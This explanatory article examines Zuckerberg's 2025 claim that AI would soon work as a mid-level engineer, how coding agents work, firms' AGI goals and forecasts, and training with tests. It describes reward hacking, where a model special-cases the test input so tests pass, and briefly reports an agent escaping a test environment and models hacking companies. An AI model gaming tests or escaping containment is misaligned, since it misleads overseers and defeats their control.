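# The race to artificial general intelligence and the claim that AI coding agents will replace mid-level engineers

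## What did Mark Zuckerberg claim about mid-level engineers?

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, predicted that Meta and its competitors would probably have an AI that year capable of working as a mid-level software engineer. A mid-level engineer takes a defined feature or fix from request to release with little supervision, but does not set a team's direction. News outlets covered the prediction widely, often under headlines about AI replacing engineers.

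Zuckerberg made the remark amid a race among several big US technology firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do, though the firms define it differently. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. An AI that did one engineer's job would fall short of both, since it might be useless at everything else. But Zuckerberg told investors in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2025) that the first company to build one would have an advantage in using it to advance its own AI research.

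### The statement and its hedges

Zuckerberg made the prediction on *The Joe Rogan Experience*, in an episode released on 10 January 2025, according to Fortune's *Zuckerberg says companies need more masculine energy* (2025). A little after the two-hour mark, Rogan brought up the fear that people will become obsolete and added that AI had already learned to code. Zuckerberg replied that "probably in 2025" Meta and the other companies working on the problem would have an AI that could "effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer" able to write code, as quoted in *Mark Zuckerberg is building an AI engineer to help with coding tasks* (Nolan, 2025). The longer transcript in Sportskeeda's *Mark Zuckerberg makes dire prediction on AI replacing "mid-level engineers" by 2025* includes "I think" before the prediction.

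He added that such a system would be "really expensive to run" at first and that engineers could then make it more efficient. Over time, he said, much of the code in Meta's apps and in the AI it produces would come from "AI engineers instead of people engineers".

So the answer has two halves, and only one of them has a date. The year 2025 goes with the existence of a system that is roughly as good as a mid-level engineer. The part about AI building much of the code "instead of people" comes later, at a time Zuckerberg did not specify. In neither half did he say that Meta would dismiss engineers, in 2025 or at all. His comment on what would happen to people was that they would be more creative and free to do "kinda crazy things", a line that appears in ITPro's *A sign of things to come in software development?*

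Zuckerberg narrowed the claim over the next three weeks. In a Facebook post that Nolan reported on 24 January, he wrote that Meta was working on an "AI engineer" that would supply some of the code for its own research and development. On the earnings call of 29 January, he said he expected 2025 to be the year when it "becomes possible to build" an agent with the coding and problem-solving abilities of a good mid-level engineer, which is a weaker claim than saying Meta would "have" one. When an analyst asked about new products later in the call, he said he did not expect an AI engineer to be "extremely widely deployed" that year, but thought 2025 would lay the groundwork for a much more dramatic change in 2026 and beyond. He also doubted that Meta would sell the agent to outsiders any time soon, since the goal was to speed up its own work.

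On the same call, Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, described a much more modest role for the company's tools at that point. An AI coding assistant was helping engineers write code faster. Meta wanted it to begin generating some code changes by itself, and Li's examples were automating tool updates and improving the quality of existing code, the sort of engineering work that teams put off.

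### How "have" became "replace"

The word "replace" appeared in headlines within a day. The Express Tribune's 11 January headline, *Zuckerberg announces Meta plans to replace mid-Level engineers with AIs this year* (2025), presented a forecast about technology as a staffing plan. The article below it reversed the plan, stating that Zuckerberg intended to replace AI agents with mid-level engineers. TheCable's *AI will soon replace mid-level engineers at Meta, says Zuckerberg* had a similar headline but included his hedged quotation, so readers could compare the two. Sportskeeda reported Zuckerberg as saying that big corporations would replace a handful of their employees that year, a claim that does not appear in the remarks it transcribed.

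More careful outlets also interpreted Zuckerberg's claim as being about replacing engineers. The headline of Shibu (2025), *Meta Is Building AI That Can Write Code Like a Mid-Level Engineer*, mentions only writing code, but the text describes an AI that "can replace mid-level engineers". ITPro wrote of AI "doing the work of" these engineers in its headline, and in its first sentence wrote that Meta might start replacing them in 2025. Futurism acknowledged that Zuckerberg "doesn't explicitly say" he would replace his staff, but inferred it from the rest of his answer.

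Headline writers seem to have combined the date from the first half of Zuckerberg's answer with the replacement of people by machines from the second. The phrase "instead of people engineers" in the second half does describe replacement, though it concerns who writes the code and leaves open who keeps a job. 404 Media's *Zuckerberg says everything I say leaks in leaked meeting audio* lists "the possibility of replacing software engineers with AI" among the things he later repeated to staff at a company meeting. It is therefore fair to read his answer as being about replacing engineers in the long run, but wrong to read it as an announcement that Meta would replace its mid-level engineers in 2025.

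Coincidental timing encouraged the misreading. In the week after the podcast, Zuckerberg told staff that Meta would cut about 5% of its workforce. Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg warns Meta staff of intense year ahead* (2025) reported that the cuts were aimed at low performers and that Meta planned to hire replacements, which it would have had little reason to do if it expected software to take over those jobs. Li's guidance on the earnings call is further evidence against the misreading. Meta had ended 2024 with over 74,000 employees, 10% more than a year earlier, and she expected technical roles to drive most of the headcount growth in 2025.

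### What junior, mid-level and senior engineers do

Software firms rank engineers mainly by how much work they can be trusted to do without supervision. Meta's ladder for engineers starts at E3. The Pragmatic Engineer, an industry newsletter, matches E3 and E4 to the first two grades of software engineer at other big technology companies and E5 to senior engineer. The interview-training firm Design Gurus calls E4 "mid-level" and puts it at roughly two to five years of experience. According to Igor Podkhodov, an engineering manager who has worked at Meta, E3 engineers move up to E4 when they show they can lead work on a feature independently, deliver it by the date they estimated and keep the quality of the code high. To reach E5, he wrote in the careers-forum thread *How does up or out work*, an engineer must have an effect on the whole team.

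Other employers divide the levels in much the same way. At the file-storage company Dropbox, an entry-level engineer carries out defined tasks with specific guidance and goes to a manager when stuck (*IC1 Software Engineer*). On Dropbox's version of the ladder for engineers who specialise in testing, an engineer one grade up takes a defined project from design to rollout and works out the solution alone (*IC2 Software Development Engineer in Test*). An engineer at the next grade handles ambiguous, open-ended problems (*IC3 Software Development Engineer in Test*). In Britain, the Federation for Informatics Professionals (FEDIP) expects ordinary developers to run the services they build and spot faults once customers are using them (*Developer*). It expects senior developers to also understand the whole system and work with other disciplines on what the team should build (*Senior Developer*).

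An ordinary bug makes the differences easier to see. Suppose that users of a calendar app complain that reminders for some meetings arrive an hour late. Somebody has to take the complaint through these stages:

- **Diagnosis.** The engineer reproduces the fault and finds that it affects only weekly meetings that someone created before the clocks changed. The app stored each meeting's distance from Greenwich time ("one hour ahead") when it should have stored the place ("Paris").
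- **Fix.** The engineer changes the code to store the place, and writes a script to correct the meetings already in the database.
- **Tests.** They add an automatic test that creates a weekly meeting running across a clock change. It fails on the old code and passes on the new.
- **Review.** They open a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code, and a colleague reads it. The colleague asks what happens when two guests live in countries that change their clocks on different dates.
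- **Release.** The new version goes to 1% of users, then to everyone.
- **Monitoring.** The engineer watches the error logs and the complaints for some days, ready to undo the change.

A junior engineer would typically get only part of this task, after a lead has found the cause and asked them to change how one file stores the time and add the test. A mid-level engineer gets the complaint itself and has to find the cause and fix the reminders. A senior engineer might notice that three other parts of the product each calculate time differently, and would have to decide whether to repair this one, rebuild them all, or leave them alone because the team has more urgent work.

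Typing code is only part of this work, and probably a small part for a bug like this. The fix might be a dozen lines long.

### How a coding agent works on the same bug

A coding agent is a language model that pursues a goal someone gives it by reading files, editing code, running tests and correcting itself in a loop. It works through a whole task without further instructions, whereas earlier coding assistants suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed.

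The model only takes in text and produces text. An ordinary program around it, which engineers call a harness, does the rest. For the calendar bug, the harness sends the model the users' complaint, any standing notes about the codebase, and a list of tools the harness can run, such as searching the files, opening or editing one, or running a command. The model's first output might be a request to search for the word "reminder". The harness runs the search, adds the results to the earlier text and sends it all back to the model, which then outputs a request to open two of the files. The loop continues in the same way, with each result added to the model's next input.

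After some turns of reading, the model writes a test with a meeting that runs across the clock change, and the harness runs it. The test fails by exactly one hour, which is good evidence for the diagnosis. The model edits the code and requests the tests again. The new test may now pass while two old ones break. Their error messages are added to the text, and the model uses them to make its next edit. This feedback distinguishes an agent from a program that writes code only once. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer instead of another request, or when it reaches a limit on time or money. The last step is typically a pull request with a short description of the change.

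People are still involved at several points. Someone chose this bug over the forty others in the queue. Someone may also know a relevant fact that isn't in any file, such as that a large customer has built its own software around the faulty reminders. Some questions can't be settled from the code alone, such as what the app should do with a 2.30 a.m. meeting on the night the clocks go forward and that hour is skipped. An agent can pick an answer, and a test can check that the code gives it, but judging which answer users will like is a product decision.

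Review also matters because passing tests show only that the code satisfies the tests. A change that simply moved the late reminders an hour earlier from April onwards might pass, but it would cause new complaints in the autumn. For release and monitoring, the limit is often permission. An agent can run a release command or read an error log as easily as it runs a test, if the firm allows it to. Many firms would want a named person to approve a script that rewrites customers' data, however good the agent is. A person may therefore handle a step either because the agent can't do it or because the firm hasn't allowed it to.

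### Five claims inside one prediction

Arguments about the prediction tend to slide between five claims, each bolder than the last:

1. AI writes most of the code.
2. AI finishes an engineer's tasks unaided.
3. Engineers who work with AI ship more software.
4. Firms run smaller engineering teams.
5. Firms employ fewer engineers.

Zuckerberg's statement about 2025 comes closest to describing AI finishing an engineer's tasks. His undated remark about "AI engineers" building much of the code is about who writes it. So is an April 2025 forecast that Dwarkesh Podcast's *Mark Zuckerberg* summarizes as AI writing most of Meta's code in 18 months. The headlines were about employment. Evidence for one of the five claims does not support the next.

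AI can write most of the code while people still steer every task. Shibu quotes Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, saying in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then "reviewed and accepted". If engineers kept requesting and checking each piece, that share could rise to nine tenths without AI taking a single bug from complaint to release unaided. In another forum thread, *Zuck will replace mid level engineers with AI*, Ilya Reznik, a former staff engineer at Meta, said an algorithm would probably come to write code at E4 level but was "very very unlikely" to replace an E4 engineer in the foreseeable future. He argued that models could not reason properly, solve novel problems or set priorities, which was a judgment about the models of the time. Writing code at E4 level would still differ from replacing an E4 engineer however capable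 models became, because the job includes deciding when to leave a bug alone.

Even if agents do finish whole coding tasks, output may rise less than expected. Suppose people spend four hours diagnosing the calendar bug and writing the fix and the tests, and six hours agreeing on the right behaviour, reviewing the change, releasing it and watching it. An agent that takes over the first four hours completely leaves six of the ten, so the same people can handle at most two thirds more bugs (10 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.67). If reviewing unfamiliar code adds four hours, there is no gain. Cost also matters, as Zuckerberg acknowledged with the phrase "really expensive to run". Futurism, citing Business Insider, put a mid-level Meta engineer's salary in the middle six figures. That looks high next to Design Gurus' estimate of $300,000 to $500,000 in total pay for a *senior* engineer, but on either figure an AI engineer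 could be expensive and still cost less than a human one.

Teams also don't have to shrink when each engineer produces more. Most software teams have a list of bugs and features they never get to, and a faster team can complete more of them. Meta planned along these lines in January 2025, when Li spoke in the same remarks of giving engineers "even greater leverage" through AI and of hiring more technical staff.

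Smaller teams do not have to mean fewer engineers. Zuckerberg said in January 2026 that "a single, very talented person" could now accomplish projects that once needed big teams, as Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026) reported. A firm that goes from ten teams of eight to twenty teams of four still employs eighty people. Whether it finds twenty things worth building depends on the demand for software, which cannot be inferred from team size. By August 2026, Zuckerberg was predicting an "abundance of jobs", according to Fore (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says the future will have an ‘abundance of jobs’*. Three months earlier, Meta had begun cutting roughly a tenth of its workforce, as IBTimes UK's *Viral Zuckerberg Leaked Audio Adds New Twist to Meta Layoffs* describes.

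The employment claim is also the only one that can come true without AI. Firms cut engineers when sales fall, when borrowing gets more expensive or when they have hired too many. For this prediction, replacement means that a firm employs fewer engineers *because* AI does work they would otherwise have done. A firm can get there through layoffs or by hiring fewer people than it would have, and reduced hiring is hard to see from outside. If a firm's engineering staff grows by 5% but would have grown by 10% without the agents, the firm has replaced some engineers.

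## What are the large technology firms trying to build beyond chatbots?

Meta and its rivals want to build AGI or superintelligence, and Zuckerberg's AI engineer was part of that larger plan. The systems these firms describe would take a goal, decide on the steps and keep working for days or months, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. Coding agents already work in much this way on a smaller scale.

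The firms have different names for this goal and rarely define it in a way an outsider could test. Predictions of when it will arrive therefore depend heavily on who is speaking and how they define it.

### What each firm says it is building

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave the best-known definition of AGI in its 2018 charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition depends more on what work a system can do than on how clever it is. A model that proves hard theorems wouldn't qualify if a person had to set up and check every task. An AI that could replace every software engineer wouldn't qualify on that ability alone, because software is a small part of the economy. OpenAI doesn't specify in the charter whether physical work such as nursing or plumbing counts, or whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages.

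OpenAI has also defined AGI more loosely, in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A model could arguably meet that definition by outscoring most people on most exams, even if it couldn't do any one job.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the company's aims in *Our principles* in April 2026. Altman (2026) wrote that the goal was to put "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible, and mentioned AGI only twice. OpenAI's charter had concentrated on safety and long-term risk, as heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) pointed out, while the new principles focus on who holds power and who shares in the gains.

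OpenAI returned to the subject of AGI in June. *Built for broad benefit*, by Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), listed three goals: an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth, and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. It also rejected the idea of automating everything, calling it unfulfilling and dangerous. That fits awkwardly with OpenAI's charter, since cheap systems that outperformed people at most valuable work could automate most of it. Altman and Pachocki's answer seems to be that people should choose not to use them that way. OpenAI had also softened its research goal. It had been aiming for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, but now spoke of AI and human researchers working together, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

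Meta says it is trying to build "personal superintelligence". Zuckerberg used the term in a June 2025 memo that moved Meta's AI teams into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, the former chief executive of the data-labelling firm Scale AI. Goldman (2025) reported the memo in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* and noted that superintelligence has no agreed formal definition. In July, Zuckerberg argued that Meta had both the money to build the infrastructure and the means to reach billions of people (Fox Business, *Zuckerberg wants to give everyone their own personal superintelligence*). The word "personal" indicates who would direct the system, but not how capable it would have to be.

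Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* reports that Microsoft set up a superintelligence team in November 2025 under Mustafa Suleyman, who said it would pursue "humanist superintelligence". Suleyman described this as advanced AI that works in the service of people, which again gives a purpose but no threshold.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Fiedel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, proposed a more measurable definition. It sorts AI systems into levels by comparing them with skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "competent" AGI matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the top 10%, and a "superhuman" one beats everybody. The paper placed the ChatGPT of 2023 at the lowest level, "emerging". Depending on which level counts as AGI, a form of it already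 existed in 2023, or it would have to outperform every living person.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described a system smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks, with many copies running at once. Anthropic's more recent statements are about how such systems are built. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which the company published in 2026, reports that AI increasingly builds its own next version and proposes ways for the public to track this.

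Amazon and Elon Musk's company xAI have been less exact about their goals. Amazon named its model-building group after AGI, and in December 2024 it announced a San Francisco lab to build agents that can act on computers and in the physical world. Musk launched xAI in 2023 with the aim of understanding the true nature of the universe.

| Firm | Its term or aim | What would count as reaching it | Could an outsider check? |
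|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Partly, once someone settles which work counts |
| Google DeepMind | AGI, in levels | Matching a set share of skilled adults on non-physical tasks | Yes, given an agreed set of tasks |
| Anthropic | Powerful AI | Exceeding Nobel prize winners in most relevant fields and working alone for weeks | Partly |
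| Meta | Personal superintelligence | AI "beyond human capacity" that each person directs | No |
| Microsoft | Humanist superintelligence | Advanced AI that serves people | No |
| Amazon | AGI | Agents that act on computers and in the physical world | Only task by task |
| xAI | Understanding the universe | No stated threshold | No |

### Zuckerberg's case for personal superintelligence

Zuckerberg gave his fullest account on 10 August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words. He wrote that within a few years people would be able to use "superintelligence beyond human capacity". The essay uses the word "superintelligence" more than fifty times, but that phrase is the closest he comes to defining it.

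He describes products that would give everyone an agent working around the clock on their health, finances and career, and a tutor with "a PhD in every subject". One person could start a business that used to need a team. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and sell extra computing power through an auction.

In *Muse Wonder*, an October interview with the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026), Zuckerberg said that Muse, Meta's agent, had already used cameras in his gym to watch him practise martial arts and coached him between rounds. To do so, it wrote its own video-processing software, which he never saw. He expects everyone will soon be "writing tons of code" this way without knowing it. If he is right, a coding agent is less a specialised tool for engineers than the part of a general assistant that carries out its tasks.

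Most of the essay is about who should control superintelligence. Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to computer security and business, and concludes that safety comes from a balance of power among many agents with different owners. He thinks trying to perfect a single benevolent system is a mistake, because people's values conflict and no system could serve them all.

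The lawyer example works partly because a court has a judge and rules, and each lawyer can answer the other. Biological weapons are a harder case, since a defender with equally good AI may still need months to develop and distribute a vaccine. Zuckerberg, who partly concedes this, recommends "additional humility" about biological risk and wants governments to control the physical materials.

Zuckerberg also predicts that "Invention, not automation" will be superintelligence's greatest contribution. He argues that computing power will always be limited, so it will make more sense to use it to create valuable new things than to do existing jobs. This holds only if inventions earn more per unit of computing power than automated office work. Meta can't decide that alone, because it also depends on what other firms' customers choose to buy. Zuckerberg acknowledges this when he writes that the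 transition will be "much harder" if labs that focus on automating knowledge work take the lead.

Meta's and OpenAI's stated aims are closer than he suggests when he presents Meta as the exception among labs that mostly build AI for companies and governments. Two months earlier, OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki had promised a personal AGI to everyone on Earth.

Critics objected to both the substance of Zuckerberg's essay and the motive behind it. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. He pointed to at least three recent incidents in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. Matt Lane of the digital-rights group Fight for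 the Future agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important, but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems. In *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, the software consultant Jeremy Daly called the essay "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy".

Zuckerberg's remedy for concentrated power requires Meta and a few other companies to build enormous amounts of computing capacity, which Meta was already committed to doing. Meta therefore has an interest in his conclusion, though that doesn't make it false.

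### Spending, hiring and the fear of falling behind

Goldman reported in mid-2025 that Meta, Microsoft and Google were each spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres, and that OpenAI planned to invest $500 billion with partners over several years. The sums then rose steeply. At the start of 2026, Meta forecast capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for the year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, forecast $175 billion to $185 billion, and Amazon about $200 billion.

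Data centres take a long time to build, so firms have to order them before they know how good the next models will be. Zuckerberg told Cheeky Pint that at the end of 2025 Meta was about to spend "$100 billion, $200 billion" without having seen the models it would pay for. He said he had asked Wang, "are you sure this is going to work?" By October 2026 Meta's AI infrastructure was passing five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors.

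Meta can pay for much of this from advertising, which brought in more than $40 billion a quarter in 2025. OpenAI has no comparable business. Altman admitted that buying so much computing power "while our revenue is relatively small" looks weird, and justified it by the company's belief in "universal prosperity". A more ordinary explanation is that a lab without enough chips can't train a competitive model.

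The firms also compete for staff. Meta hired Wang as part of a $14.3 billion deal with Scale AI, and in a June 2025 memo Zuckerberg named 11 leading researchers who had come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Goldman described rumours of offers worth $100 million. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, compared the losses to someone "breaking into our home", and OpenAI began revising its pay.

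In his August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that rivals copy AI innovations within months, but that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" because customers always want the best model. He opposed any policy that would delay American releases, "even by a month". Meta had reason to feel competitive pressure because, as Chan and Ortutay noted, it had struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

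Zuckerberg also argued that once AI can improve itself, any lab that doesn't give it substantial computing power for that purpose "will inherently fall behind", which could push even reluctant labs to do so. A self-improving system might in theory get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt, and so overtake everyone else with a fraction of the world's chips. His solution, which would continue the race with more participants, is for Meta and others to build enough capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement while devoting most of it to people's own goals.

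In its charter, OpenAI feared that late-stage AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

### When do they expect AGI?

By late 2026 two founders of Google DeepMind were giving dates that might seem to meet that condition. In October, The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported that Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, expected AGI within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". In November, Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reported that Legg put the chance at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional estimate.

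Hassabis and Legg were forecasting different things. Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Few humans could pass that test. Legg's "minimal AGI" is an agent that can do the kinds of mental tasks people typically can, so it could arrive years before an AI that satisfied Hassabis. It is probably a lower bar than the one in OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform people. OpenAI could therefore accept Legg's 65% estimate and still see no obligation to stop competing.

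Altman has used another measure, predicting in March 2026 that the cognitive capacity inside data centres could exceed human capacity outside them by late 2028 (Fortune, 2026). This is partly a claim about quantity, because enough copies of a model could together do a vast amount of thinking even if no single copy could do every job.

Outside forecasters also disagree widely, partly because they define AGI differently. Lee (2026) compared several forecasts in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ended its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" but gave no definition, so nobody can say in advance what would make the prediction wrong. LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, used a strict definition, under which an AI would have to surpass the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. In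 a survey in April and May 2026, the panel's median date was 2050.

One reason to distrust the early dates is that the people giving them sell AI or raise money on its promise. A chief executive who said AGI was thirty years away would find it hard to justify spending $100 billion on it now. Benaich invests in AI companies, so he has a similar interest.

But the leaders' recent record is better than this suggests. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI researchers had also underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb was that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

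Stretching Hassabis's two to three years in the same proportion gives a range of two to nine years. This range is rough because Todd's rule comes from short-range forecasts, and a good record of predicting the next model's abilities may not carry over to something as poorly defined as AGI. The rule still weakens the case for dismissing the leaders' dates as salesmanship, and it gives some reason to doubt the panel's forecast of 2050, since the panel included superforecasters.

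### Warnings from the firms and a proposal for limits

The firms' leaders can reply that they wouldn't keep calling their product dangerous if they only wanted to sell it. According to Platformer, Altman and Amodei both spent years warning about AI's destructive potential before they published optimistic essays about it. In their June plan, Altman and Pachocki call for an international body that could slow frontier development when necessary. Amodei has called for the labs to pace their progress.

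Warnings about AI can also serve a company's interests by making its product sound powerful or giving it a say in the rules. OpenAI published proposals in April 2026 on issues ranging from taxes to the length of the working day. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) reports that critics called them a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Actions that put a firm at a disadvantage are better evidence of concern. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

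On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that all the leading labs accept limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, and that a lab could pass each threshold only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They argued that the rules must be shared so that cautious labs don't lose out to reckless ones.

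Their suggested metric is perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score means better prediction. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1/2 to the next word that actually appears in a sentence and 1/8 to the word after that. The geometric mean of the two probabilities is 1/4, and perplexity is the inverse of that mean, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

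The measure gives labs a single number to track from one generation of models to the next. OpenAI calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ". But Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Labs would also have to test their models on the same text, because some text is much easier to predict.

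Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that restraint was needed, writing that labs must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. But he thought basing a limit on loss had drawbacks that a complete scheme would need to make up for. He also noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

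Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. Kaplan points out that models learn to write code, among other things, during this stage. Labs calculate pretraining loss before it begins, so two models could have the same loss even if one had gone on to practise on a million programming problems and become far better at engineering. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore leave firms free to keep improving their coding agents.

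## Why do the firms want AI to write software first?

Software suits reinforcement learning because a computer can check much of the work. Kaplan said a limit on loss would miss this stage of training. The firms also employ many programmers, who can use a coding agent as soon as it exists, and other companies pay for the same tools. AI is itself software, so an agent that could do the engineering behind one model might help its makers build a better one. Zuckerberg described this advantage to investors.

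### How a model learns from tests

A lab could turn the calendar bug into a training exercise by undoing a fix that programmers had already made and keeping the tests that came with it. One training step then runs roughly as follows:

1. The model attempts the bug several times, say eight. Its output is partly random, so the attempts differ.
2. The harness runs the tests on each finished attempt. An attempt that passes them all scores 1 and any other scores 0. Suppose two of the eight pass.
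3. The training program subtracts the average score, 0.25, from each attempt's score. The two successes end up with +0.75 and the six failures with −0.25.
4. It then adjusts the numbers inside the model very slightly, so that everything the model wrote in the successful attempts becomes more likely and everything it wrote in the failed ones becomes less likely.

The score doesn't show which of the model's actions helped. In a successful attempt, the model may have searched for "timezone", which was useful, and also opened five irrelevant files, and the adjustment reinforces both habits. Over thousands of bugs, the model opens irrelevant files at least as often in failed attempts as in successful ones, so that habit isn't reinforced overall, while the useful search becomes more likely. If all eight attempts at a bug pass, or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns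 nothing. A lab therefore needs bugs that the model can solve only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

No person has to read any code during this process, so a lab can repeat it as often as its computing power allows. A marketing plan has no equivalent of a test. A lab could pay people to grade plans, but people are slow, and if another model does the grading, the model in training may learn to earn high grades without writing better plans. A computer can also check a formal proof in mathematics, but far fewer companies pay for proofs.

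Progress sped up when firms began using more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, a research group, found that on three of its four measures, models that reason at length before answering improved two to three times as fast as other models. It found no acceleration on the fourth. Firms had also begun giving models more computing power to answer each question, so Epoch could not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

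A bad fix can pass the tests, as with the calendar bug, and in training it earns the same reward as a good one. A model might add a line that checks for the meeting used in the test and returns the expected time, leaving every other meeting wrong. Labs can block some of these cheats by hiding the tests, but bad engineering is harder to catch. If the model copies a corrected time calculation into five files, the app works and the tests pass, but the next engineer to change the calculation has to find all five copies.

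METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw this gap when it ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks. The agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review. Models have improved a great deal since then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of task models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. But task length is a poor guide to whether a reviewer would accept the code. A lab can also reward quality, but it then has to rely on the kind of human or AI judgement that tests let it avoid.

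### Selling coding agents, and using them

A firm that builds a coding agent can watch its own programmers use it the same day and fix whatever annoys them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them.

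Coding agents also use a lot of what the firms sell. Developers who connect to a model through its programming interface generally pay by the amount of text it reads and writes. A chatbot can answer a simple question in one pass, but an agent working on the calendar bug may need dozens, with more text to read each time.

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times the $1.16 billion it took in a year earlier, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026). This total covers everything Anthropic sells, so it only sets an upper limit on the company's coding revenue. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but Rijo attributed $72.4 billion of that to non-cash accounting charges.

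Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Anthropic has focused on businesses and programmers, while OpenAI has a huge consumer product, so the difference fits the idea that coding is unusually lucrative. It doesn't prove it, because Anthropic also started from a smaller base.

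Anthropic plans to put the money back into AI research. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which examines the company's stock-market filing, describes "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, as the core of the business plan. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve this.

### The feedback argument

The argument that automating engineers would speed up AI goes in steps:

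1. Agents take over part of the engineering in AI research, such as writing code for experiments, repairing crashed training runs and watching the ones in progress.
2. Researchers can then test more ideas each month.
3. Some of those ideas produce a better model from the same amount of computing power.
4. The better model makes a better coding agent.
5. That agent takes over more of the engineering, and the cycle repeats, faster than before.

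Researchers call this cycle recursive self-improvement when AI does all of the work. Better agents also add to the cycle by bringing in more revenue, which the firms spend on more computing power.

According to the essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, AI research consists largely of optimising complex software, running experiments and building interfaces, and much of that is software engineering. The AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. They expected automation to begin with coding, which it did. Jack Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 455* that, by May 2026, the vast majority of people he met at the leading labs and around Silicon Valley were coding entirely through AI. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so the people he meets are probably unusually keen on AI.

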